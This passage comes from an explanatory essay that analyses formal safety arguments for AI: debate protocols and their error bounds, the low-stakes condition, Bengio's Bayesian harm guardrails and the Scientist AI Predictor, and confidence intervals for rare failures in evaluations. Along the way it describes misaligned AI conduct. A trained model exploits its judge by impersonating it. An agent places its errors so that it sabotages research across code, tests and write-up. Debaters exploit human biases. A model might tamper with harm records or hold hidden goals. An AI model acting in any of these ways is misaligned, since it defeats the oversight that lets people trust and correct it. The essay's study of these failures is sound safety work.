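Later theory has removed part of the dependence on training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a critic. The critic can either show that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim to dispute.

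Suppose the prover falsely claims that most studies support a conclusion, and says that two thirds of them do. At most half really do, so the prover is wrong about at least a sixth of all the studies. A critic that picks one of the claimed supporting studies at random therefore finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the prover claims that only 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, the critic might have to check all 50, but the rules let it object instead.

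Li and colleagues extend this to any way of combining subclaims. The critic can use the prover's answers to calculate how often to pick each subclaim, which gives it at least a $1/s$ chance of finding a false one at every level. Over $d$ levels, it exposes a false answer with probability at least $s^{-d}$. With $s=4$ and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, and repeating the debate 4,714 times raises it to 99%. With ten levels, reaching 99% takes about 4.8 million debates.

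This is a finite bound for a single question and depends only on $s$ and $d$, whereas the estimator's theorem covers an average over many questions. The critic's strategy is also an explicit calculation that works against any prover, so a developer doesn't have to find out whether training has produced a good critic. It remains open whether training has produced an honest prover, and whether that prover can find stable arguments for the answers people need. Li and colleagues also assume that the human judges the last subclaim correctly.

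They prove that no protocol can do much better without using further structure in human judgement. If the best available argument has stability $s$ at each step, finding a flaw takes on the order of $s^d$ human judgements. Another theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), predicts that the number of checks a judge needs grows only logarithmically. However, it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open whether debates between language models behave this way.

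### What happens when people train and test debaters

Experiments measure finite runs directly and don't require an equilibrium. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate with ordinary training in which a language model acts as the judge. Without an opponent, the trained model learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it or by declaring that a problem was flawed. With debate, accuracy on held-out problems stayed at its peak as training continued instead of declining. Debate took longer to reach that peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

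This is good evidence that debate can improve a training run. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because their problems had known answers, whereas the safety case is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Debate doesn't always help the judge either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports results on programming problems and abstract puzzles, with judges weaker than the models they assessed. Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. The paper didn't study whether training on these judgements would work.

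Systematic errors by the judge are a particular problem because more training doesn't remove them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out, but a debater could learn to win by steering the debate towards claims that people reliably get wrong. According to a report on the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit such biases. Buhl and colleagues regard good human input as one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They also leave blank a second evidence box, for the claim that the relevant questions have stable arguments.

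### Errors that a model can place

Suppose claims 1 and 2 hold and the agent is wrong at most once in a thousand actions. In ordinary learning theory, the distribution of the data determines where the errors fall. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model capable enough to choose where they fall.

For example, an agent might take 10,000 actions in a research project where sabotage requires errors at three points: the experiment's code, the test that would reveal the fault, and the final write-up. If each action is wrong independently with probability 0.001, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. An agent that chooses its errors can make only those three and sabotage the project every time, with an error rate of 0.03%, well below the limit of 0.1%.

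Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as it could. They then argue that sabotage takes at least $Z$ errors, and that the agent can't make that many in one run. In their setting, the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

An average error rate doesn't establish that the agent stays below $Z$. With 10,000 actions per run and an error rate of 0.1%, the agent averages ten errors per run. If $Z$ is 100, an agent whose errors were independent would reach it less than once in $10^{60}$ runs. But an agent that makes 100 errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same error rate and reaches $Z$ in 10% of its runs. The developers would need a limit on the errors in each run as well as the average.

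As a further safeguard, a separate checking model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each check misses 10% of false papers and the checks are independent, all five checks in a set of five will miss only one false paper in 100,000, but if they all miss the same papers, the rate stays at 10%.

### The low-stakes condition

The third and fourth claims use an idea from *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. If the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much harm.

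Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost compared with the best alternative, assuming aligned behaviour from then on. Let $k$ be the latency, meaning that the model deciding at step $t+k$ has been able to train on all the data up to step $t$. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is a total utility within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt T)$$

of what an aligned model would achieve. The symbol $O$ hides a constant $C$ that Christiano doesn't specify. Buhl and colleagues add a term, $\rho\varepsilon'T$, because debate leaves an error rate of $\varepsilon'$ even at equilibrium. Suppose that a decision can cost at most $1,000, the latency is 100 decisions and $\varepsilon'$ is 1%. With both hidden constants set to 1, the figures are:

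| Decisions $T$ | Most that could be lost, $\rho T$ | Loss while adapting, $\rho k\sqrt T$ | Loss from remaining errors, $\rho\varepsilon'T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| 100 million | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

For the first 10,000 decisions, the adaptation term is at least as large as the maximum possible loss, so the bound is vacuous. In general, it is vacuous for the first $(Ck)^2$ decisions. If $C$ were 10 instead of 1, that would be the first million. Without a value for $C$, nobody can say whether a deployment of a given length is past this point.

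As the number of decisions grows, the average adaptation loss per decision approaches zero, but the loss from remaining errors doesn't. In the example, that loss stays at $10 per decision and makes up most of the bound beyond 100 million decisions.

The bound also depends on how training behaves. The standard proof requires a convex loss, which rules out separate local minima, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Christiano acknowledges this and offers a heuristic argument instead. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, that failure limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. This argument makes a similar bound plausible for neural networks, but it doesn't give a value for $C$.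 It also assumes a perfect objective, and constructing a good one is the problem that the low-stakes setting is meant to isolate.

Irreversible mistakes break the condition. In the earlier example with two buttons, one wrong press loses a reward of 1 at each remaining step, so $\rho$ is about $T$. The bound is then at least of order $T\sqrt T$, more than the total reward available. Christiano doesn't claim that the condition holds for the world as a whole, and warns that things can also go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Buhl and colleagues think that their data centre may meet the condition, but that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't.

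### Criticism from safety engineering

Engineers have used safety cases for decades, and some object to how AI researchers have adopted the idea. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until people stop using it. They argue by analogy that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They find that most safety cases for advanced AI focus on whether to deploy a finished system and include little about earlier choices. They also want developers to identify hazards systematically, reduce each one as far as is practicable, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

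The debate sketch addresses part of this criticism, since its central evidence concerns how developers train the agent and it includes further training during deployment. It covers hazards less well, because Buhl and colleagues name three threats from the agent (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but work through only the first. They describe the document as a sketch with hypothetical details and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

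Feakins and colleagues don't offer another way to show that training has reached an equilibrium, and they expect formal methods to struggle with networks this complex. But the records they ask for would help reviewers judge any evidence that training has reached one. Suppose a developer trains twenty pairs of debaters, none near an equilibrium, and applies a check that wrongly passes such a pair 5% of the time. On average, one pair will pass. A safety case that covers only the pair chosen for deployment could leave out the other nineteen.

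## Bayesian bounds on harm and the Scientist AI proposal

The safety case for debate depends on how an AI system's training went. Another way to prevent harm is to estimate the risk of each action just before the system takes it, and block the action if the risk is too high. The true risk depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows, so the estimate has to consider several possible theories.

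### Safety bounds that improve with computing power

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award in 2018, set out such a plan in 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. His AI would consider many hypotheses about the world, each in the form of a computer program. A hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to describe has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. Before taking action $a$ in context $c$, the AI uses its data $D$ to search for a hypothesis $h$ with

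$$P(h,\text{harm}\mid a,c,D)>\text{threshold},$$

and it drops the action if it finds one. With a threshold of 1%, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 5% blocks any action that it considers 50% likely to do harm, because the product is 2.5%. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.5% can't block anything. The rule relies on the correct hypothesis staying plausible as data come in, so that it can block an action it considers harmful.

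No computer can calculate the posterior over all programs, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate it. He aims for safety guarantees that "will converge to an exact upper bound on risk" as computing power grows and learning methods improve. In this limit, the data stay fixed and the network gets closer to the posterior.

Bengio worries most about a network that gives a plausible hypothesis far too little probability. Giving an implausible hypothesis too much probability only makes the AI too cautious, and sampling from the network can reveal the mistake. But suppose a hypothesis has a true posterior probability of 20% and the network gives it one in a million. Ten thousand samples from the network will miss it 99% of the time, much as the insurer's records missed the million-dollar claim. Bengio suggests drawing samples from a second, more exploratory model and making sure the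 network's hypotheses include every theory humans have written down. He says that more computing power could in principle drive the training errors to zero, but he gives no rate.

### A bound that holds eventually

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds of this kind for a system that can calculate the posterior exactly. They compare the problem to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the safe choice is to listen to the member who predicts the highest risk. If some fit better than others, the committee can give less weight to the implausible ones.

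The set of theories must be countable, meaning that one could number them, and it must contain the true theory $\tau^*$ with a positive prior probability. The first bound also assumes that the observations $Z_1,Z_2,\dots$ are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories are identical. Then, with probability one,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P(\tau^*\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t)=1.$$

This is posterior consistency, which follows from a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. On average, each observation shifts the log odds between the true theory and a rival towards the true theory by the KL divergence between the two.

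Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory gives heads a 60% chance. The log-odds in favour of the truth then rise by 0.020 per toss on average. Starting from even odds, they average about 20 after 1,000 tosses, or odds of 700 million to one. If the rival theory gives heads a 50.1% chance, the log-odds rise by only 0.000002 per toss on average and take about 1.5 million tosses to average 3, or odds of 20 to one.

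Let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm from an action according to theory $\tau$, and let $p_t(\tau)$ be the theory's posterior probability after $t$ observations. The guardrail, the part of the system that blocks actions, uses the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product $p_t(\tau)\,h(\tau)$. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

$$p_t(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ge p_t(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ge p_t(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

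Dividing by $p_t(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$, so the guardrail's estimate is at least the true risk. Posterior consistency implies that this holds for all $t$ after some $N$.

Before $N$, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a popular theory has a posterior of 99% and gives a 2% risk of harm, while the true theory has a posterior of 1% and predicts harm with certainty. The products of posterior and risk are 0.0198 and 0.01, so the guardrail uses the popular theory and estimates a risk of 2%. The data can't show whether $N$ has passed, because checking would require knowing which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues note that further assumptions about the theories would yield a rate of convergence, but their result doesn't include a rate.

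They also show that the posterior can go wrong when the true theory isn't in the set. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only available theories give heads a 60% or a 40% chance. The posterior then switches forever between favouring one and favouring the other. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads over tails is ordinary, and it produces odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to one for the 60% theory. So the posterior puts almost all its probability on a false theory, and more tosses won't correct this.

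### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's observations depend on its own earlier choices, so they are not independent draws from one distribution. The second bound allows for this, and it rests on a fact about the quantity $W_t=1/p_t(\tau^*)$, which is large when the true theory looks implausible. By Bayes' rule, an observation $z$ changes it to

$$W_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_\tau p_t(\tau)P_\tau(z)}{p_t(\tau^*)P_{\tau^*}(z)},$$

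where $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under $\tau$, given everything observed so far. To average over what might happen next, multiply by $P_{\tau^*}(z)$ and add up over all $z$. The factor $P_{\tau^*}(z)$ cancels, the remaining probabilities add up to at most one, and the average is at most $1/p_t(\tau^*)=W_t$.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. So the chance is at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. Applied to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, the inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior never falls below $\delta$ times the prior.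 If the prior is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior stays at or above 0.5% forever.

The guardrail can therefore keep a set $I_t^\alpha$ of credible theories and use the highest risk that any of them predicts. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ qualifies. Writing $h_t$ for the risk of the action considered at step $t$, the two bounds are

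$$\Pr\left(\exists N\;\forall t\ge N:\;h_t(\tau^*)\le h_t(\tilde\tau_t)\right)=1$$

and

$$\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr\left(\forall t:\;h_t(\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\in I_t^\alpha}h_t(\tau)\right)\ge1-\delta.$$

The second bound holds from the agent's first action, not only after some unknown time. But the user has to know the prior probability of the true theory, or at least a lower limit on it. With a prior of $2^{-L}$ and a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $5\times10^{-303}$ for $\delta=0.05$. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out could then block an action. The paper lists this excessive caution as the first of its open problems. Another is how to correct for errors when a neural network only approximates the posterior.

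The limit on how far the truth's posterior can fall is close to the best possible. For example, the true theory might have a prior of 1% and assign a probability of 5% to a particular first observation, to which its only rival assigns 100%. If the two theories make the same predictions afterwards, there is a 5% chance that the truth's posterior drops to about 0.05% and stays there, however much data follow.

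The set of credible theories also helps when ordinary data cannot distinguish between two theories. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, so the odds between them never change. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory that predicts harm itself counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

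### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones. Its average reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list, shared by all arms, have a one. Each payout adds random noise with variance 1. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but the machine explodes and ends it early if a single reward exceeds a limit. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

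Four guardrails each blocked any arm whose estimated risk of explosion was above a threshold $C$. If a guardrail blocked every arm, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk | Result over 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Risk under the true hidden list | Almost no deaths when $C$ is small, many at $C=0.1$ |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all lists, weighted by posterior | No deaths when $C$ is small, frequent deaths when it is larger |
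| First bound | Risk under the list with the highest product of posterior and risk | Very cautious |
| Second bound | Highest risk in the credible set | Few deaths and little reward with $\alpha$ near 0, frequent deaths with $\alpha$ near 1 |

Raising $\alpha$ let the agent earn more reward up to a point, but at $C=0.1$ and a high $\alpha$, explosions came so early that the agent began to lose reward. The guardrail based on the first bound was conservative even though the agent's choices violated the assumption of independent data.

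The cheating guardrail shows that a limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of an episode to the same level. If every action has a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is $1-0.9^{25}$, or 93%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

For the second bound to hold with 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. At the first step, an $\alpha$ this small keeps all 1,024 lists in the credible set, including the list of ten ones, which gives every arm its highest possible average reward. The explosion limit is the average of the best arm's expected reward, which is about 4.1. With $C=0.1$, the guardrail allows only arms whose own list has at most two ones. In 57% of episodes no arm meets this condition, so the episode ends before the agent acts.

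A larger $\alpha$ lets the agent play but weakens the theorem's guarantee. With $\alpha$ above $1/1{,}024$, the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate will ever be at least as high as the true risk. In the simulations, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when $\alpha$ was large and the true risk was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

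### The accuracy of the Scientist AI

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing his proposal under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave formal arguments about Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

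The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so a web page saying that the Earth is flat is recorded as the fact that somebody wrote this. The Predictor has to explain why it was written, and one possible explanation is that the Earth really is flat. Separate code controls what happens to each answer and withholds it if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

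The training target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$ given a dataset of $n$ observations. Bengio and colleagues describe their accuracy claims as "asymptotic in data and compute", and the two limits do different work:

$$Q_t\to P_n\;\text{ as computing power grows},\qquad P_n\to P_\infty\;\text{ as data grow}.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the Predictor after $t$ training steps, and $P_\infty$ is the posterior given unlimited data.

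One result concerns overconfident answers, such as when the Predictor puts a risk below 1% and the posterior puts it above 2%, an error of more than one percentage point. The paper assumes that the share of queries with errors above any fixed size tends to zero as training continues, and concludes that the share of overconfident answers does too. The deduction is correct, but it assumes that training converges. For a related result, the paper argues that enough computation will bring the Predictor close to $P_n$ because $P_n$ is the only minimum of the training objective. A unique minimum isn't sufficient by itself, since training can take extremely long to reach it.

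In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that data are finite and exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They say that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory, and that a user can allow for errors with safety margins and by withholding uncertain answers. But learning theory also has many finite-sample bounds, and setting a safety margin requires some knowledge of the error. Suppose the guardrail may release an answer only if the posterior risk is below 1%, and the Predictor estimates 0.4%. The answer is acceptable if the estimate is off by at most 0.5 percentage points, but if it could be off by 0.7, the risk could exceed the limit. The paper leaves measuring such errors to future work.

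Another appendix proves a version of safety in the limit. Let $a_H(Q)$ be the amount by which deploying $Q$ behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a harmful event $H$, compared with never answering, as judged by $P_n$. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest acceptable value, the claim is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}a_H(Q_t)=a_H(P_n)\le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

The inequality is an assumption about the ideal posterior, and a limit on each answer doesn't ensure that it holds. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add up, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2.2%.

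The equality can also fail because the guardrail switches abruptly at its threshold. If the ideal posterior's estimate for an answer lies exactly on the threshold, the ideal guardrail withholds the answer, but a Predictor whose estimates approach that value from below would release it at every step of training. A slightly stricter threshold for the Predictor avoids this problem.

With these points settled, the limit would still hold even if the Predictor were dangerous at each of the first ten billion steps. The authors recognise this and offer the result only as a fallback for readers who reject the assumptions of their main theorem, which covers every step.

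### Two factors that nobody can compute

The main theorem is about the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one with $a_H(Q)>A_{\text{safe}}$. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so a developer can't know in advance which Predictor will result. Let $\nu_t$ be the distribution of possible Predictors at training step $t$, where $\nu_0$ is the distribution before training, and let $\mathcal A$ be the set of dangerous Predictors.

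The proof sorts Predictors into bands $B$ of nearly equal training loss. The first factor, $R_{\text{shell}}$, is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training:

$$R_{\text{shell}}=\sup_B\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B).$$

The second, $C_{\text{bad}}$, limits how much training can multiply that share within a band:

$$\forall t\;\forall B:\quad\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B).$$

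The rest takes one line:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)=\sum_B\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at any step. Unlike a limit theorem, this bound applies to a single finite run. It depends on both the initial share and the increase during training, and Bengio and colleagues state that neither is "directly computable in practice".

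The theorem requires a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$, which is a very weak condition. If the loss has an upper limit, there are finitely many bands, and some finite constant works as long as training can't produce kinds of Predictor that had probability zero at the start. Even a training method that always produced a dangerous Predictor would meet this condition. Its $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be at least $1/R_{\text{shell}}$, so the bound would be at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

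The authors expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ mainly because of what they call consequence invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for explaining the fixed dataset, but never for what happens after people act on its answers. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations.

One of their examples shows a limit of this protection. A number moves left or right at random, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor that satisfies their formal symmetry condition can still steer the number to zero, though it can't steer it to 5 from both sides, because the condition requires it to treat 5 and −5 alike.

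They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors with a given loss make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$.

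Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the independence assumption behind the number accounts for almost all of the reduction. If one misunderstanding, such as a failure to recognise a certain style of manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. Neural networks treat similar inputs similarly, so shared errors are a realistic possibility. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic misunderstanding would have to be rare among Predictors with similar loss, and would usually conflict with other things the Predictor has learned.

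A further appendix attempts to estimate the sparsity from geometry. In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ matter for the harm. The Predictor is dangerous if more than a share $v$ of its squared error lies in those $m$ dimensions. For $v>m/d$, the probability of this is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

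The full bound multiplies this by correction factors, including one for how far training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors. The authors expect the logarithm of that factor to be of order $m$ but give no constant. Let $d$ be a million and $m$ be 10,000, and suppose the corrections together multiply the bound by $e^{10{,}000}$. If danger requires 10% of the squared error to lie in the harmful dimensions, the bound is about $10^{-27{,}030}$. If 2% is enough, the first factor is $10^{-850}$, but the corrected bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

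Experiments could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large. A developer could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would count against the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Sampling random untrained networks doesn't solve the problem, because the relevant ones are those that happen to have a loss as low as a trained network's. Such networks are rare. For example, a Predictor that guesses has a chance below $10^{-160}$ of answering at least 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate the probability of such rare cases.

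### From the theorem to the announcement

The paper's abstract says that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is small under assumptions about training and about the rarity of such Predictors. LawZero's July 2026 announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, describes the chance as "extremely small" under "clearly stated conditions". This summary is fair only if readers understand that one of the conditions is that the two factors are small. Readers could easily think the authors had calculated the small probability. The announcement doesn't mention that nobody can compute the factors, or that the accuracy claims are asymptotic.

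LawZero acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions, isn't an absolute guarantee, and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. Its claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" goes further than the paper, which says that the same training constraints support both but that a useful system needs separate evidence of accuracy. A guardrail can also make a system less useful by withholding answers, just as blocking actions did in the bandit experiment.

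A smaller difference concerns the word "disinterested". According to the announcement, the system "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The 14 July version of the paper says that the Predictor "is given no stake", and that training is designed to ensure this. The second wording describes what developers do and leaves open whether a particular trained network has developed goals anyway.

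Bengio used stronger language in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, two months before the paper came out. He called a bad outcome "astronomically unlikely" and said the probability of a challenging and harmful goal succeeding would be exponentially small. He also promised an "asymptotically small, vanishingly small probability", which mixes a claim about the limit with one about actual runs.

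In the same interview, Bengio said that adding noise to training could help secure the guarantees. The paper lists theoretical and empirical study of how noise affects $C_{\text{bad}}$ as future work. 80000_Hours (2026) announced the episode on a forum as *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. This headline matches his stated belief, but the theorem covers only the Predictor.

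Critics have objected to both the mathematics and the larger plan. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* praises the 2024 harm bounds as a precise first step, but identifies two assumptions that future work has to overcome: that the set of theories contains the true one, and that the set is countable. It adds that no theorem about training can stop someone from turning a safe predictor into an agent by adding other software. Bengio doesn't dispute this, and intends to build such agents himself with the Predictor as a guardrail. He told 80,000 Hours that technical safety isn't enough without international agreements.

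*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper partly answers this objection. Its Predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers by treating each one as an outside intervention, and training never rewards it for those effects.

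The objection that the network might have hidden goals is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor with such goals would either reveal them in its explanations, which must be in ordinary language, or make coordinated errors of a kind that is rare under their theorem. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

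The first systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his current mathematics requires training from scratch, which is expensive, and that fine-tuning an existing model loses the guarantee. He expects early versions to be rough systems where "probably the math doesn't apply", though he thinks they will probably be fine. LawZero therefore plans to fine-tune existing models and train small ones from scratch, and to measure whether they become more honest without losing ability. Even measuring ability has proved difficult. Most of the openly available models the team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, which Bengio takes as a sign that their developers had trained them to do well on those tests.

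## What can be shown about one trained model

If the mathematics doesn't cover LawZero's first systems, people will have to judge those systems by examining them. A developer can test a finished model without knowing anything about how its training went.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose a developer freezes a model's weights, draws $n$ prompts at random from those that users will send, and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

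$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

For 3,000 tests, the rule of three gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. This finite-sample bound has no unknown constant and holds for any training method and any number of parameters. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 2.2%, because it allows for the much larger random variation of a fair coin.

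A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the figure is no higher than about one, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. Even then, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses could be as high as 63%, and showing that this chance is below 5% takes about 58 million such tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the developer has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

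### Error bars from the central limit theorem

When researchers publish error bars for language models, they usually take them from the central limit theorem. If a model fails on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With no failures, $\hat p$ and the margin of error are both zero, however few the questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such zero-width intervals on real benchmarks, including one with 20 questions on using software tools and one with 15 competition math problems. Other intervals extended below 0% or above 100%.

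They also measured how often the intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 200 datasets of each size. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with smaller datasets.

That average understates the problem for safety tests, where failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time, it will pass every question in 37% of 100-question datasets. The interval then contains only zero and misses the true failure rate, so its coverage is only about 63%.

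Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but calculates the margin from each candidate failure rate instead of from the observed one. A Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, though it is often wider than necessary. These are the upper ends of the 95% intervals after a test with no failures:

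| Tests | Central limit theorem | Wilson | Bayesian | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The values in the last three columns are slightly higher than the rule of three gives because a two-sided interval allots half of its 5% risk to errors in the other direction.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the interval assumes. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally no worse than that of the central limit theorem interval. For a safety claim, the Clopper-Pearson interval's guaranteed coverage seems worth a little extra width.

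Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every dataset size, and a standard correction to the central limit formula failed on small ones. They accept using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes reliable, because that depends on context and is hard to determine in advance.

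### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. A developer can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this by the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random.

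They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is often close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

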